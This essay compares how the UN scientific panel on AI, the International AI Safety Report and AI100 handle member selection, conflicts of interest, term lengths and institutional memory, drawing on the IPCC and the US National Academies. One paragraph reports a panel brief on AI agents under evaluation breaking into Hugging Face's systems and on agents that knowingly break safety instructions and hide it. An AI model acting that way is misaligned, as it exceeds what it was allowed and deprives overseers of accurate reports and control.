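# Keeping rotating expert assessment bodies on AI candid and consistent over time

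## The bodies that assess AI, and how the IPCC and the National Academies work

An expert assessment body is a group of specialists that judges and summarises existing research for decision-makers without doing new research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the US National Academies have run similar committees for much longer. AI now has several such bodies. Stanford University launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, usually called AI100, in 2014. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. In 2025 the United Nations set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

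All of these bodies report at intervals, and their authors change over time. Experts do this work for a few years at most, usually alongside another job, so a body that is meant to last has to replace them. Each cycle (the period from the start of work on one report to the start of work on the next) can therefore begin with people who did not work on the previous report. They may come under pressure from governments, companies or funders, and they may not know why their predecessors preferred one word to another. Readers will compare the two reports to see what has changed.

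A body in this position needs three things. *Candor* means that a report states what its authors think the evidence supports, including unwelcome findings and their own disagreements. *Institutional memory* is what a body still knows about its earlier judgements, methods and mistakes after its members have changed. *Comparability* means that a reader can tell whether a difference between two reports reflects a change in the world, the evidence, the method or only the wording. If one edition calls large job losses "unlikely" and the next calls them "possible", the labour market may have changed, better studies may have come out, the new panel may have weighed the old studies differently, or the new authors may only have chosen a different word. A minister who cannot tell which of these happened learns little from the second report.

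### How the aims get in each other's way

Asking every panel the same questions makes their answers comparable but limits candor, because the report has no place for a danger that nobody had in mind when writing the questions. AI100 had a similar problem with its choice of subject. Its first panel, in 2016, had little time and wrote about life in North American cities, which left military uses of AI outside its scope, as Grosz and Stone (2018) acknowledged in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. (Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that chose the subject, and Peter Stone chaired the panel.) The second panel, in 2021, used military AI as a case study within one answer. By November 2026 the third panel had made it one of twelve main takeaways, where Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists it as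 a transformative force in active conflicts. The UN panel cannot cover the subject because governments confined it to non-military AI.

Institutional memory can also reduce candor. The easiest way to keep knowledge is to keep the people who have it, and people who made a forecast have a reason to defend it. AI100's third panel revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated scaling, meaning how far AI would improve with more computing power and data. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice of a talk by the panel's chair, describes this part of the report. At least one member, Toby Walsh, had also served in 2021. A panel made up mainly of 2021 members could have asked the same question, but they would have been examining their own predictions.

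Memory also makes editions harder to compare, since a body that remembers what went badly last time will want to do things differently. After consulting widely, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Anyone who compared only the tables of contents might conclude that worries about copyright had faded. To guard against that, they recorded the change in a footnote, which takes little effort but is easy for a new team to forget.

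### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

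More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly made its appointments in February 2026. Leila Minkara, at the UN's information centre in Washington, gives the term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. All 40 terms therefore end on the same day, and the resolution contains no rule on reappointment. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

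The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members may present evidence relevant to a policy choice but may not recommend one. They can also issue thematic briefs, short reports on one subject, whenever they think one is necessary. Each annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups, and the co-chairs answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year.

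The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report, which it called preliminary, in July 2026. The panel's members had three months to prepare it, during which they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

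The panel's members had full discretion over the content of the report, which they describe as a broad consensus that does not commit each of them to every point. The UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. A paid secretariat supports the experts and organises the work under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Staff who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on anything of substance.

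Countries disagreed about this independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel for administrative and governance guidance, and richer countries opposed any such link, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its writer, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the bargaining well but saw it from their side.

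### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of what the science shows about advanced AI. The first full edition of the resulting report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chairs this body too. Two lead writers, several chapter leads and a larger writing group work under him, more than 30 people in all.

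Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues limit the panel's role to technical feedback. It comments on a consolidated draft, as do senior researchers and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers then incorporate comments "where appropriate", and no government approves the final text.

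According to the front matter, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. These statements are consistent if the writers decide as a group and the chair answers for what they decide. This arrangement depends more on a single chair than the UN's does. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

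The UN panel and the safety report are closely connected, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected sources would be. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the safety report. The safety report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel, and the UN panel cites the safety report as evidence on the pace of AI progress.

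### The One Hundred Year Study

No governments take part in AI100. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, designed it after commissioning a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, when he was president of the field's main scientific society. Stanford accepted his proposal in 2014, and an endowment pays for the study. The plan is to repeat the same kind of assessment every five years for at least a century.

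A standing committee of experts, whose membership rotates, oversees the project between reports. Every five years the committee recruits a study panel and writes its charge, the document that sets the panel's subject and questions. The 2016 and 2021 panels had 17 members each, and the 2026 panel, under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, had 12. Since 2021 the charge has included standing questions, which the committee puts to every new panel in the same or nearly the same words.

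AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), gives some idea of how long an assessment takes. The committee commissioned two preparatory workshops in 2019 and wrote the panel's charge that summer. The panel began work in the autumn of 2020 and published in September 2021. Its acknowledgements thank the committee for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices", so the people who commission the panel also read its drafts closely. AI100 names both the committee and the panel as the report's authors, which leaves it unclear who would prevail if they disagreed about a sentence.

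Five years is a long gap between reports in this field. Wooldridge's panel warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The AI Index, a separate project, partly fills the gap by tracking numbers every year.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Delegates from its 195 member governments meet in a plenary, which sets the budget and the rules and elects a Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the work for one assessment cycle. Three working groups each produce a report: one on the physical science of climate, one on its impacts and on adaptation, and one on cutting emissions. Each group has a small paid staff, called a technical support unit, but the authors are volunteers. Appendix A to the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* contains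 the full procedure for preparing the reports.

Work starts with scoping, in which experts meet to draft an outline of the chapters and their topics. The plenary then debates, amends and agrees the outline, so governments have a say in which questions the report covers before anyone starts writing it.

Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the Bureau members of the working group choose among the nominees. They look for expertise and for a mix of regions, of men and women, and of first-time and returning authors. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments. The 2021 physical-science report had 234 authors and review editors.

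The authors then write a series of drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, which goes out with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials and journalists read. Governments can comment again on the final draft of that summary. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and after publication the IPCC publicly posts the drafts, comments and answers.

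The last step is approval, for which the IPCC is best known. Delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors in the room. Every sentence needs the delegates' consensus, so governments can block any of them. This can change what the summary conveys, but the authors can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Delegates "accept" the chapters without editing them, which means they agree that the long report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. When all three working groups have finished, the authors combine the results in a synthesis report, whose summary goes through the same line-by-line procedure.

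An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the sixth, which the pandemic delayed, ran from October 2015 to July 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a six-year cycle would span about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. An AI body that copied the IPCC's timetable would be describing systems that were no longer in use. It could still copy individual steps of the procedure, since several of them take only weeks.

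### How the National Academies run a study

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences, a private organisation, in 1863 to advise the US government. It now works with sister academies of engineering and medicine. Its main product is the consensus study, a report that a committee writes to answer a question from a sponsor, usually a federal agency and sometimes Congress.

A National Academies study depends heavily on its statement of task, the written question that the committee must answer. Academies staff negotiate the statement with the sponsor, and a governing board approves it before the study begins. The sponsor can shape the study considerably at this stage but has little influence afterwards.

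The Academies then appoint the committee, which often has ten to twenty members, all unpaid. They post the provisional names for public comment, and staff check the members for conflicts of interest and the committee for balance. Since 1997 federal law has required these steps for any committee whose advice an agency wants to use.

A National Academies committee gathers evidence in meetings that the public can attend, where the sponsor may speak like any other witness. Only members and Academies staff are present when the committee debates its findings and drafts its report, so members can propose or drop ideas without press coverage. The IPCC's authors also draft in private, but they must then defend their summary in front of governments, whereas an Academies committee never has to defend its report in front of its sponsor.

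The finished draft goes to independent reviewers whose identities the committee does not know. The committee must respond to each comment but need not accept it, and a separate Report Review Committee must approve the responses before the report can be released. After publication, the Academies name the reviewers but keep their comments confidential, whereas the IPCC publishes both. The sponsor receives the finished report at release or shortly before and cannot change it. Most studies take a year or two.

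After that the committee normally disbands, but the Academies return to some subjects repeatedly. They have surveyed astronomers' priorities for their field about once a decade since the 1960s, and Congress ordered a long series of reviews, one every two years, on the health effects of Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. In both cases a new committee had to decide what to do with its predecessor's conclusions, as a new AI100 panel does.

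### The five side by side

| Body | Founder | Who picks the authors | Size | Interval | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40 | One year, plus thematic briefs | The panel |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Report leadership; governments nominate only advisers | Over 30 writers | About one year | Writing team, with the chair responsible |
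| AI100 | Stanford, on Horvitz's proposal, 2014 | Standing committee | 12 to 17 | Five years | Study panel, after the committee's comments |
| IPCC | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Working group Bureau, from nominees | Hundreds | Six to seven years | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters |
| National Academies study | Academies, at a sponsor's request | Academies | Often 10 to 20 | Usually once | Committee, subject to institutional review |

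The IPCC's plenary adopted its rules of procedure and can amend them, and the UN's biodiversity panel works the same way. The Assembly's resolution on the AI panel contains neither rules of procedure nor a method for making them, so the 40 members have had to decide how to work while also writing reports. The Council on Foreign Relations says the rules are missing because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Governments can reopen the panel's terms of reference at a review the Assembly plans for its session beginning in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' term.

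## Appointing members: interests, balance and length of term

The General Assembly's resolution lets the UN panel set its own procedures but is fairly detailed about who may join. The choice of members affects candor in several ways. Whoever picks them can pass over people likely to reach unwelcome conclusions. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the people who grant it, and a member whose employer appears in the report has a reason to soften its wording. Readers cannot watch the drafting, so they have to judge these pressures from what the body publishes about its members and how they were chosen.

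### How the UN panel got its members

Governments considered a more independent method than the one they adopted. A May 2025 draft would have had an appointment committee of 20 people choose the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A plenary would have elected ten committee members from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. The final text drops the committee and has the Secretary-General draw up the list of names.

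The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered unpaid posts and asked for a form and a CV of up to three pages. About one applicant in 65 succeeded. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money on AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the reviewers may have had their own preferences about who sat on the panel.

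The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported. This second complaint has some basis, because the UN's public accounts give the selection criteria but not how the reviewers ranked candidates against them.

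Ukraine objected to one member, Russia's nominee Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said that his close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", could be a conflict of interest. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists a narrower role, managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could only abstain. A single vote on 40 names helps candor by making it hard for a government to remove one scientist whose views it dislikes, but it also means that nobody has to examine a particular member's conflict in public.

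### How the IPCC and the National Academies choose

Each government nominates IPCC authors through a "focal point", the official who handles IPCC business. Britain's focal point works in the energy department, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report* (2025). The IPCC reports that governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people for the report now in preparation, and that the Bureau chose 664, from 111 countries.

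Bureau members each mark their first and second preferences among the nominees. The technical support unit then drafts a list from these preferences and a set of criteria, as the IPCC explains to would-be authors. The criteria include a range of scientific views and a mix of regions and of new and returning authors. The UN resolution calls for balance of region and gender and an interdisciplinary perspective, but not for a range of views or a mix of new and returning members.

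The IPCC also opens up to newcomers at the nomination stage. According to *Order of Scientific Assessment*, a scholarly chapter on how the IPCC selects its authors, the work until then stays mostly among the Bureau and the experts at the scoping meeting, many of whom organisers know from earlier reports. By the time most authors join, veterans have already shaped the outline.

The National Academies do more of their selection in public. A 1997 court ruling would have brought their committees under the general rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so Congress added section 15, which sets separate rules for them. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint and give the public a reasonable chance to comment, before the appointments if practicable. They must make their best efforts to keep the committee "fairly balanced" and to avoid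 members with a relevant conflict of interest. If they appoint someone with a conflict, they must disclose it promptly and determine that it is unavoidable.

Section 15 therefore allows conflicts only if they are publicly disclosed. One weakness is that the Academies themselves decide whether a committee is balanced and whether a conflict is unavoidable. An outsider who disagrees can still use the published names and biographies to object during the comment period. The UN resolution requires candidates to declare their interests when they are nominated and, if appointed, to keep the declarations up to date. It does not specify who should judge the declarations or when a member should stand aside, and the public gets no chance to comment on candidates.

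### What outsiders can learn about the UN panel's interests

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the panel should be, but they broadly agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations counted four members out of 40 whose main job is at a large US technology firm. According to the UN's page, they work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the Salesforce member is also a professor at Stanford. More broadly, 11 of the 40 biographies mention a technology firm or bank that the member works for, runs or helped to found, though several of these firms are small.

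For example, the executive summary of the panel's first report cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to show what AI has done for science. Joëlle Barral, a panel member, leads AI research at Google DeepMind. The example is fair, and most panels would have used it. But members' declarations are not public, so readers cannot find out whether Barral helped choose it or stood aside.

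Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has undertaken not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the panel. This would cover a manager at Meta or a ministry in Tokyo telling a member what to write, but not the views a member already holds after ten years in the industry, or the wish to stay on good terms with an employer who has given no instruction.

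The panel also depends on donors. The resolution provides secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, which must be public. The first report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. The fund gives away part of the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

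Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised how little this list tells a reader. It gives no amounts, no split between money and help in kind, and no conditions. They called this a reason for itemised disclosure and were careful to add that it was not evidence of capture. They know the subject from inside, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. (Their critique appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has itself received money from the Omidyar Network. Clean hands are hard to find in this field.)

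In September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the funding, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the panel assesses, and wrote that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

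Four days earlier the panel had published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected and safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A panel that wanted to please OpenAI's backers would hardly have written this, but it is only one brief, and outsiders cannot see findings that its authors chose to omit.

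A donor's interests need not push a report towards leniency, either. Tucker and colleagues complained that the first report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but said readers could not tell whether the panel had ranked the topics by importance or just reflected who was on it. A form covering shares and salaries will not reveal this, but a balance of views among the members might.

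The UN does manage conflicts of interest to some extent. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from particular subjects. Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, considers this good practice. His description is compatible with the UN's admission to Byline Times, since agreeing on recusals means recognising some conflicts. Readers still do not know whose conflicts these were or what they concerned.

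Other international bodies publish more about their members' interests, or at least assign a named group to review them. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them and reports to the governments' plenary, as it did in Lima in October 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every member's declaration and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no report can be tied to one government's money. The committee would probably be the easiest of these to add, and without it nobody would be responsible for acting on the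 published declarations.

### The 2006 dispute over the National Academies

The National Academies faced a similar dispute even though they published the names of their committee members. In July 2006 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer advocacy group, published *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, which examined the backgrounds of the members of 21 Academies committees. It found that nearly one in five members had direct financial ties to companies or industry groups with a stake in the outcome of the study. It also found that about half of the committees had members with an identifiable bias and no member with a different outlook to balance them.

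The Academies defended their screening, and much of the dispute is about definitions. Their 2003 policy counts only current interests as conflicts. A consultancy that ended last year is part of a member's background, which staff weigh when they balance the committee, so any count that includes past consultancies will be higher than the Academies' own. The policy also distinguishes a conflict from a point of view, such as a toxicologist's long-held position that a certain pesticide is safe. The remedy for a point of view is to appoint someone who disagrees.

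The Academies are right that a tie does not make a finding wrong, and a count of ties cannot show that any report would have read differently without them. The criticism about balance is harder to answer with a definition, because the policy itself prescribes offsetting one outlook with another. But that criticism depends on the center's own judgement of who leans which way.

By a count like the center's, one in ten members of the UN panel would have an interest through employment alone. The figure would be higher if it included consultancies, shares and research grants, but outsiders cannot calculate it while the declarations remain private.

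### Whether a panel needs people from the companies

The usual argument for appointing members from industry is that the people who know frontier AI best mostly work for its developers or receive funding from them. Much of this is true. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the UN panel's first report noted that some developers now restrict access to models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Outside researchers without access cannot study those models. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that industry pays for much of AI research, so a professor's laboratory may depend on the same firms.

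This is a good argument for hearing from company scientists, but a weaker one for making them authors. Employees are seldom free to pass on confidential results, so as members they mostly contribute skill in reading the published evidence. That skill is valuable, but a body can get a fair amount of it in other ways. Academies committees can question company scientists in open meetings, and company staff can comment on drafts as reviewers.

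A panel can also limit where industry members sit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while governments were still negotiating, proposed a main committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Below it would be four working groups of similar size, each with up to three people with industry ties. Company scientists would have helped to assess the evidence without controlling the annual report. The United Nations University (2025) also recommended that such bodies draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest.

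The IPCC has no general ban on industry experts in its author teams (IPCC, 2021), and the participants chosen for the scoping meeting of its seventh report included one from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company (IPCC, 2024). An oil company's employee on a team of climate scientists can argue about the cost of cutting emissions, but the temperature records and most of the models come from universities and public agencies, and colleagues can check what the employee says. This precedent is less reassuring for AI, because much of the evidence about the newest systems comes from the firms themselves. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers grading their own safety but relies on developers' figures for its claims about capabilities.

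The Academies' test of whether a conflict is "unavoidable" would suit this situation, because it applies to each person separately. An appointing body would have to state publicly what a company scientist knows that no available outsider does. That statement would be easy to write for someone who has trained or tested the most capable models, but harder for someone who applies AI to farming or medicine, since many universities do the same work.

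### What three-year terms do to continuity

All terms on the UN panel end in February 2029. Resolution 79/325 contains nothing on staggering terms so that they end in different years, and it neither provides for renewal nor forbids it. If the Assembly appoints 40 new people, nobody who wrote the 2028 report will be on the panel that writes the next one.

Some members might apply again. If all 40 were among 2,600 applicants to the next open call and the UN gave them no preference, the expected number to return would be below one (40 places × 40 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 0.6). The real figure should be higher because experience would presumably count, but no rule guarantees it. The IPCC explicitly considers the mixture of new and experienced people when it selects authors, and 53 per cent of the sixth report's authors were new to the process. The same proportion on a panel of 40 would leave about 19 people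 who had done the work before.

If a third of the panel left each year, in groups of 13, 13 and 14, then 26 or 27 of the 40 members would always have served the year before. Staggering would keep total continuity the same but avoid a year in which everyone is new. Over three annual changeovers, the present arrangement carries over 40 members, then 40, then none, and the staggered one carries over 27, 27 and 26, for a total of 80 in each case. A year with an entirely new panel could be a bad one for an annual report. The first panel had only three months to write its first report, and a new one appointed in February 2029 might get little more.

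Even with staggered terms, a report and the one three years after it would have no author in common without renewals, so the panel would also need records and staff that outlast its members. If half the members whose terms ended each year stayed for a second one, about 33 of the 40 would carry over from one year to the next. But a single nonrenewable term is better for candor. Members who could be renewed would spend their first term knowing that the Secretary-General and the Assembly would soon decide whether to keep them, and the Assembly consists of the governments whose policies the reports bear on.

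Annual changeovers would also require the Assembly to vote on members every year, which would give a government that disliked the latest report a prompt opportunity to object. If members served four-year terms and half the panel left every two years, the Assembly would vote less often and 20 experienced members would remain after each changeover.

The UN has staggered the terms of a new body's members before. Judges of the International Court of Justice serve nine years, but when the Assembly and the Security Council elected the first 15 in 1946, five received only three years and five received six. The Secretary-General drew lots to decide which judges got the shorter terms. The AI panel's members already have equal terms, so to stagger them the Assembly would have to lengthen some before February 2029. It could, for instance, let 13 members leave on time, keep 13 for one more year and keep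 14 for two. The Assembly's planned review of the terms of reference would be a convenient time to decide this.

### The same people on several bodies

Some continuity in AI assessment comes from people who move between bodies. Yoshua Bengio, who has led both the safety report and the UN panel, is the clearest case. His last documented term with the safety report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal by November. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. The UN panel had to write its first report quickly, and it presumably helped that Bengio, one of its co-chairs, had already produced two similar reports.

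Such overlap makes agreement between two bodies weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose that two panels each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree they are right about 94 per cent of the time (64 ÷ 68). If the second panel always adopts the first one's answer, their agreement adds no evidence and the figure stays at 80 per cent. If it adopts the answer half the time and judges for itself otherwise, the figure is about 86 per cent.

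Nobody knows where the UN panel and the safety report fall between these cases. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel have had a role in the safety report: Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir as senior advisers, Hoda Heidari as a member of the first edition's writing group, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's representative on its advisory panel. Most of the UN panel's 40 members have no known role in the report. When both bodies warn that safeguards lag behind capabilities, a minister should give the shared warning more weight than a warning from one body, but less than warnings from two independent bodies.

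Overlapping roles also raise conflicts that no single institution is responsible for checking. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, without competition, because the safety report needed researchers and writers who answered to him as its chair. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but a minister told the House of Lords that the law did not oblige them to publish the assessment. A British research programme whose advisory board includes Bengio also awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, his non-profit. The government says the board plays no part in choosing grants. Kahl presents these points as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

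As a remedy, he proposes only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the appointment. An assessment body could go a little further with almost no extra work by listing in each report the authors who also worked on the other assessments it cites. If two bodies agreed, readers would then know how many authors the bodies had in common.

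## Handing knowledge from one panel to the next

If the General Assembly appoints 40 new people to the UN panel in February 2029, they will be able to read everything their predecessors published. But only the predecessors will know why they wrote "may" where an earlier draft had "will", why they left out certain studies, and which disagreements they settled and which they covered with a vague sentence to finish on time. They will also have search lists, spreadsheets and the code behind the charts. Without this knowledge and material, the new panel will have to redo some of the work and may change a judgement without realising it.

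The IPCC's third and fourth reports are inconsistent on sea-level rise, and new science explains only part of the difference. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer also traced it to changes in how the IPCC organised the report and how the authors worked together, according to *Bridging in network organisations* (Venturini, De Pryck and Ackland, 2022). A reader comparing the two reports would probably have attributed all of it to new science.

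### Authors who come back

The simplest way to keep knowledge is to reappoint some of the people who have it, and the IPCC does this often. Venturini and colleagues listed 5,554 people who had served as government delegates or in senior author roles during the first five cycles. Nearly a quarter of them, 1,316, had done the same job in the same working group in more than one cycle. Only 226 had worked for two working groups within one cycle, although the IPCC formally encourages this kind of link.

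By this count, 20 per cent of the fifth report's authors had served before. The IPCC reported 27 per cent, probably because it included people who returned in a different role or group. For the sixth report, it reported 47 per cent. If it counted the same way both times, the IPCC seems to be relying more on experienced authors.

Experienced authors also tend to be influential. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) found that US and UK institutions dominated the careers of the people who wrote the fifth report's volume on cutting emissions. *Narrowing the climate field* (Hughes and Paterson, 2017) looked at 44 of these people, made up of the 20 most central in the network of co-authored papers and all those whose work the volume cited more than 15 times. Fifty-seven per cent of the 44 had worked on at least two earlier cycles.

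A survey by Hughes and Paterson suggests that returning authors came to the first meeting already knowing the procedure and many of the people. Some authors from developing countries felt "alone" and reported that the most eminent members mostly talked to each other. Veterans also knew that authors often publish papers to fill the gaps an assessment has exposed, and they had the contacts to do it in time for the next one. But only 62 of the 275 people surveyed replied, so these experiences may not be typical. Some of the veterans' influence must also come from their scientific standing, which is partly why the IPCC invites them back.

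The main weakness of relying on returning authors is that they eventually leave. Venturini and colleagues note that many of the longest-serving participants in the fifth cycle did not take part in the sixth, most probably because of their age.

Only 6 per cent of the fifth cycle's government delegates had served before, but a few of those had been attending for decades. Khalid Abuleif, a Saudi delegate affiliated with the oil company Saudi Aramco and the petroleum ministry, took part in at least four of the first five cycles. In an argument over a sentence, a delegate like him may remember better than the authors how the previous wording came about. If a body replaced all its authors at once, governments would have this advantage in every discussion of its earlier work.

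### Staff who leave with the report

The IPCC's permanent staff do little of the scientific work. According to *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 InterAcademy Council review requested by the UN and the IPCC, the Geneva secretariat is the only operational unit that stays active between reports. At the time, it had ten people, who mostly organised meetings and travel and managed the budget and website. The technical support units know much more about how the authors reached their conclusions, because their staff compile the drafts, coordinate the review and deal with the authors throughout. Each unit has the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, and the home country of one of the working group's co-chairs pays for it. When the report is finished, the working group disbands. Switzerland hosted the physical-science unit for the fifth report and France for the sixth.

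This arrangement caused trouble in the winter of 2009–10, when journalists and scientists pointed out an error in the fourth report about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The people who could most easily have explained the claim had moved on to other jobs. The IPCC took more than a month to issue a statement, which did not make clear whether there had been an error. The InterAcademy Council reported that the IPCC's leaders blamed a vacant communications post and a breakdown in relations between the secretariat and the disbanded working groups and support units.

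The council's reviewers wanted the IPCC to have more continuity in its management but to change its leaders more often. They proposed an executive committee to act between the annual plenaries, with members serving until their successors were in place. An executive director, who would be a senior scientist, would stay until governments had elected the next co-chairs. But the director, the IPCC's chair and the co-chairs would each serve for only one assessment. The rules then allowed a chair two terms, or about 12 years, which the reviewers thought too long for "a field as dynamic and contested as climate change".

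Governments adopted some of the recommendations. By November 2010 the IPCC was implementing those on transparency, uncertainty, unpublished sources and communications, and had left the management changes to committees that would report the following May, according to the InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director*. In May 2011 the plenary created the executive committee but filled it with the IPCC's own leaders and left out the independent members. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and limited leaders to one term in the same post, with room for exceptions. It did not create the post of executive director, so a Secretary still runs the office. It also did not make the support units permanent, and they still depend on their host countries.

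The risk of depending on one country became clear in February 2025, when NASA ended the contract for the support unit it provided to the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. The contract ended mid-cycle, as Axios reported and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* recounts. In Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, a longtime IPCC contributor called these units the "core machinery" of a working group. Katherine Calvin, the group's American co-chair, also lost her job as NASA's chief scientist but kept her IPCC role, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Governments had elected her to the IPCC post, so Washington could not take it away, but the support staff had no such protection.

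Two months later, the US National Climate Assessment lost its staff and its authors. Congress requires this report, but a consulting firm under contract to NASA supplied most of the staff and money for the programme that produces it. According to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*, the government cancelled the contract in April 2025 and a few weeks later dismissed the hundreds of scientists who had begun work on the next edition. A legal duty to publish a report does little to preserve knowledge if the people who have it work on a contract the government can cancel.

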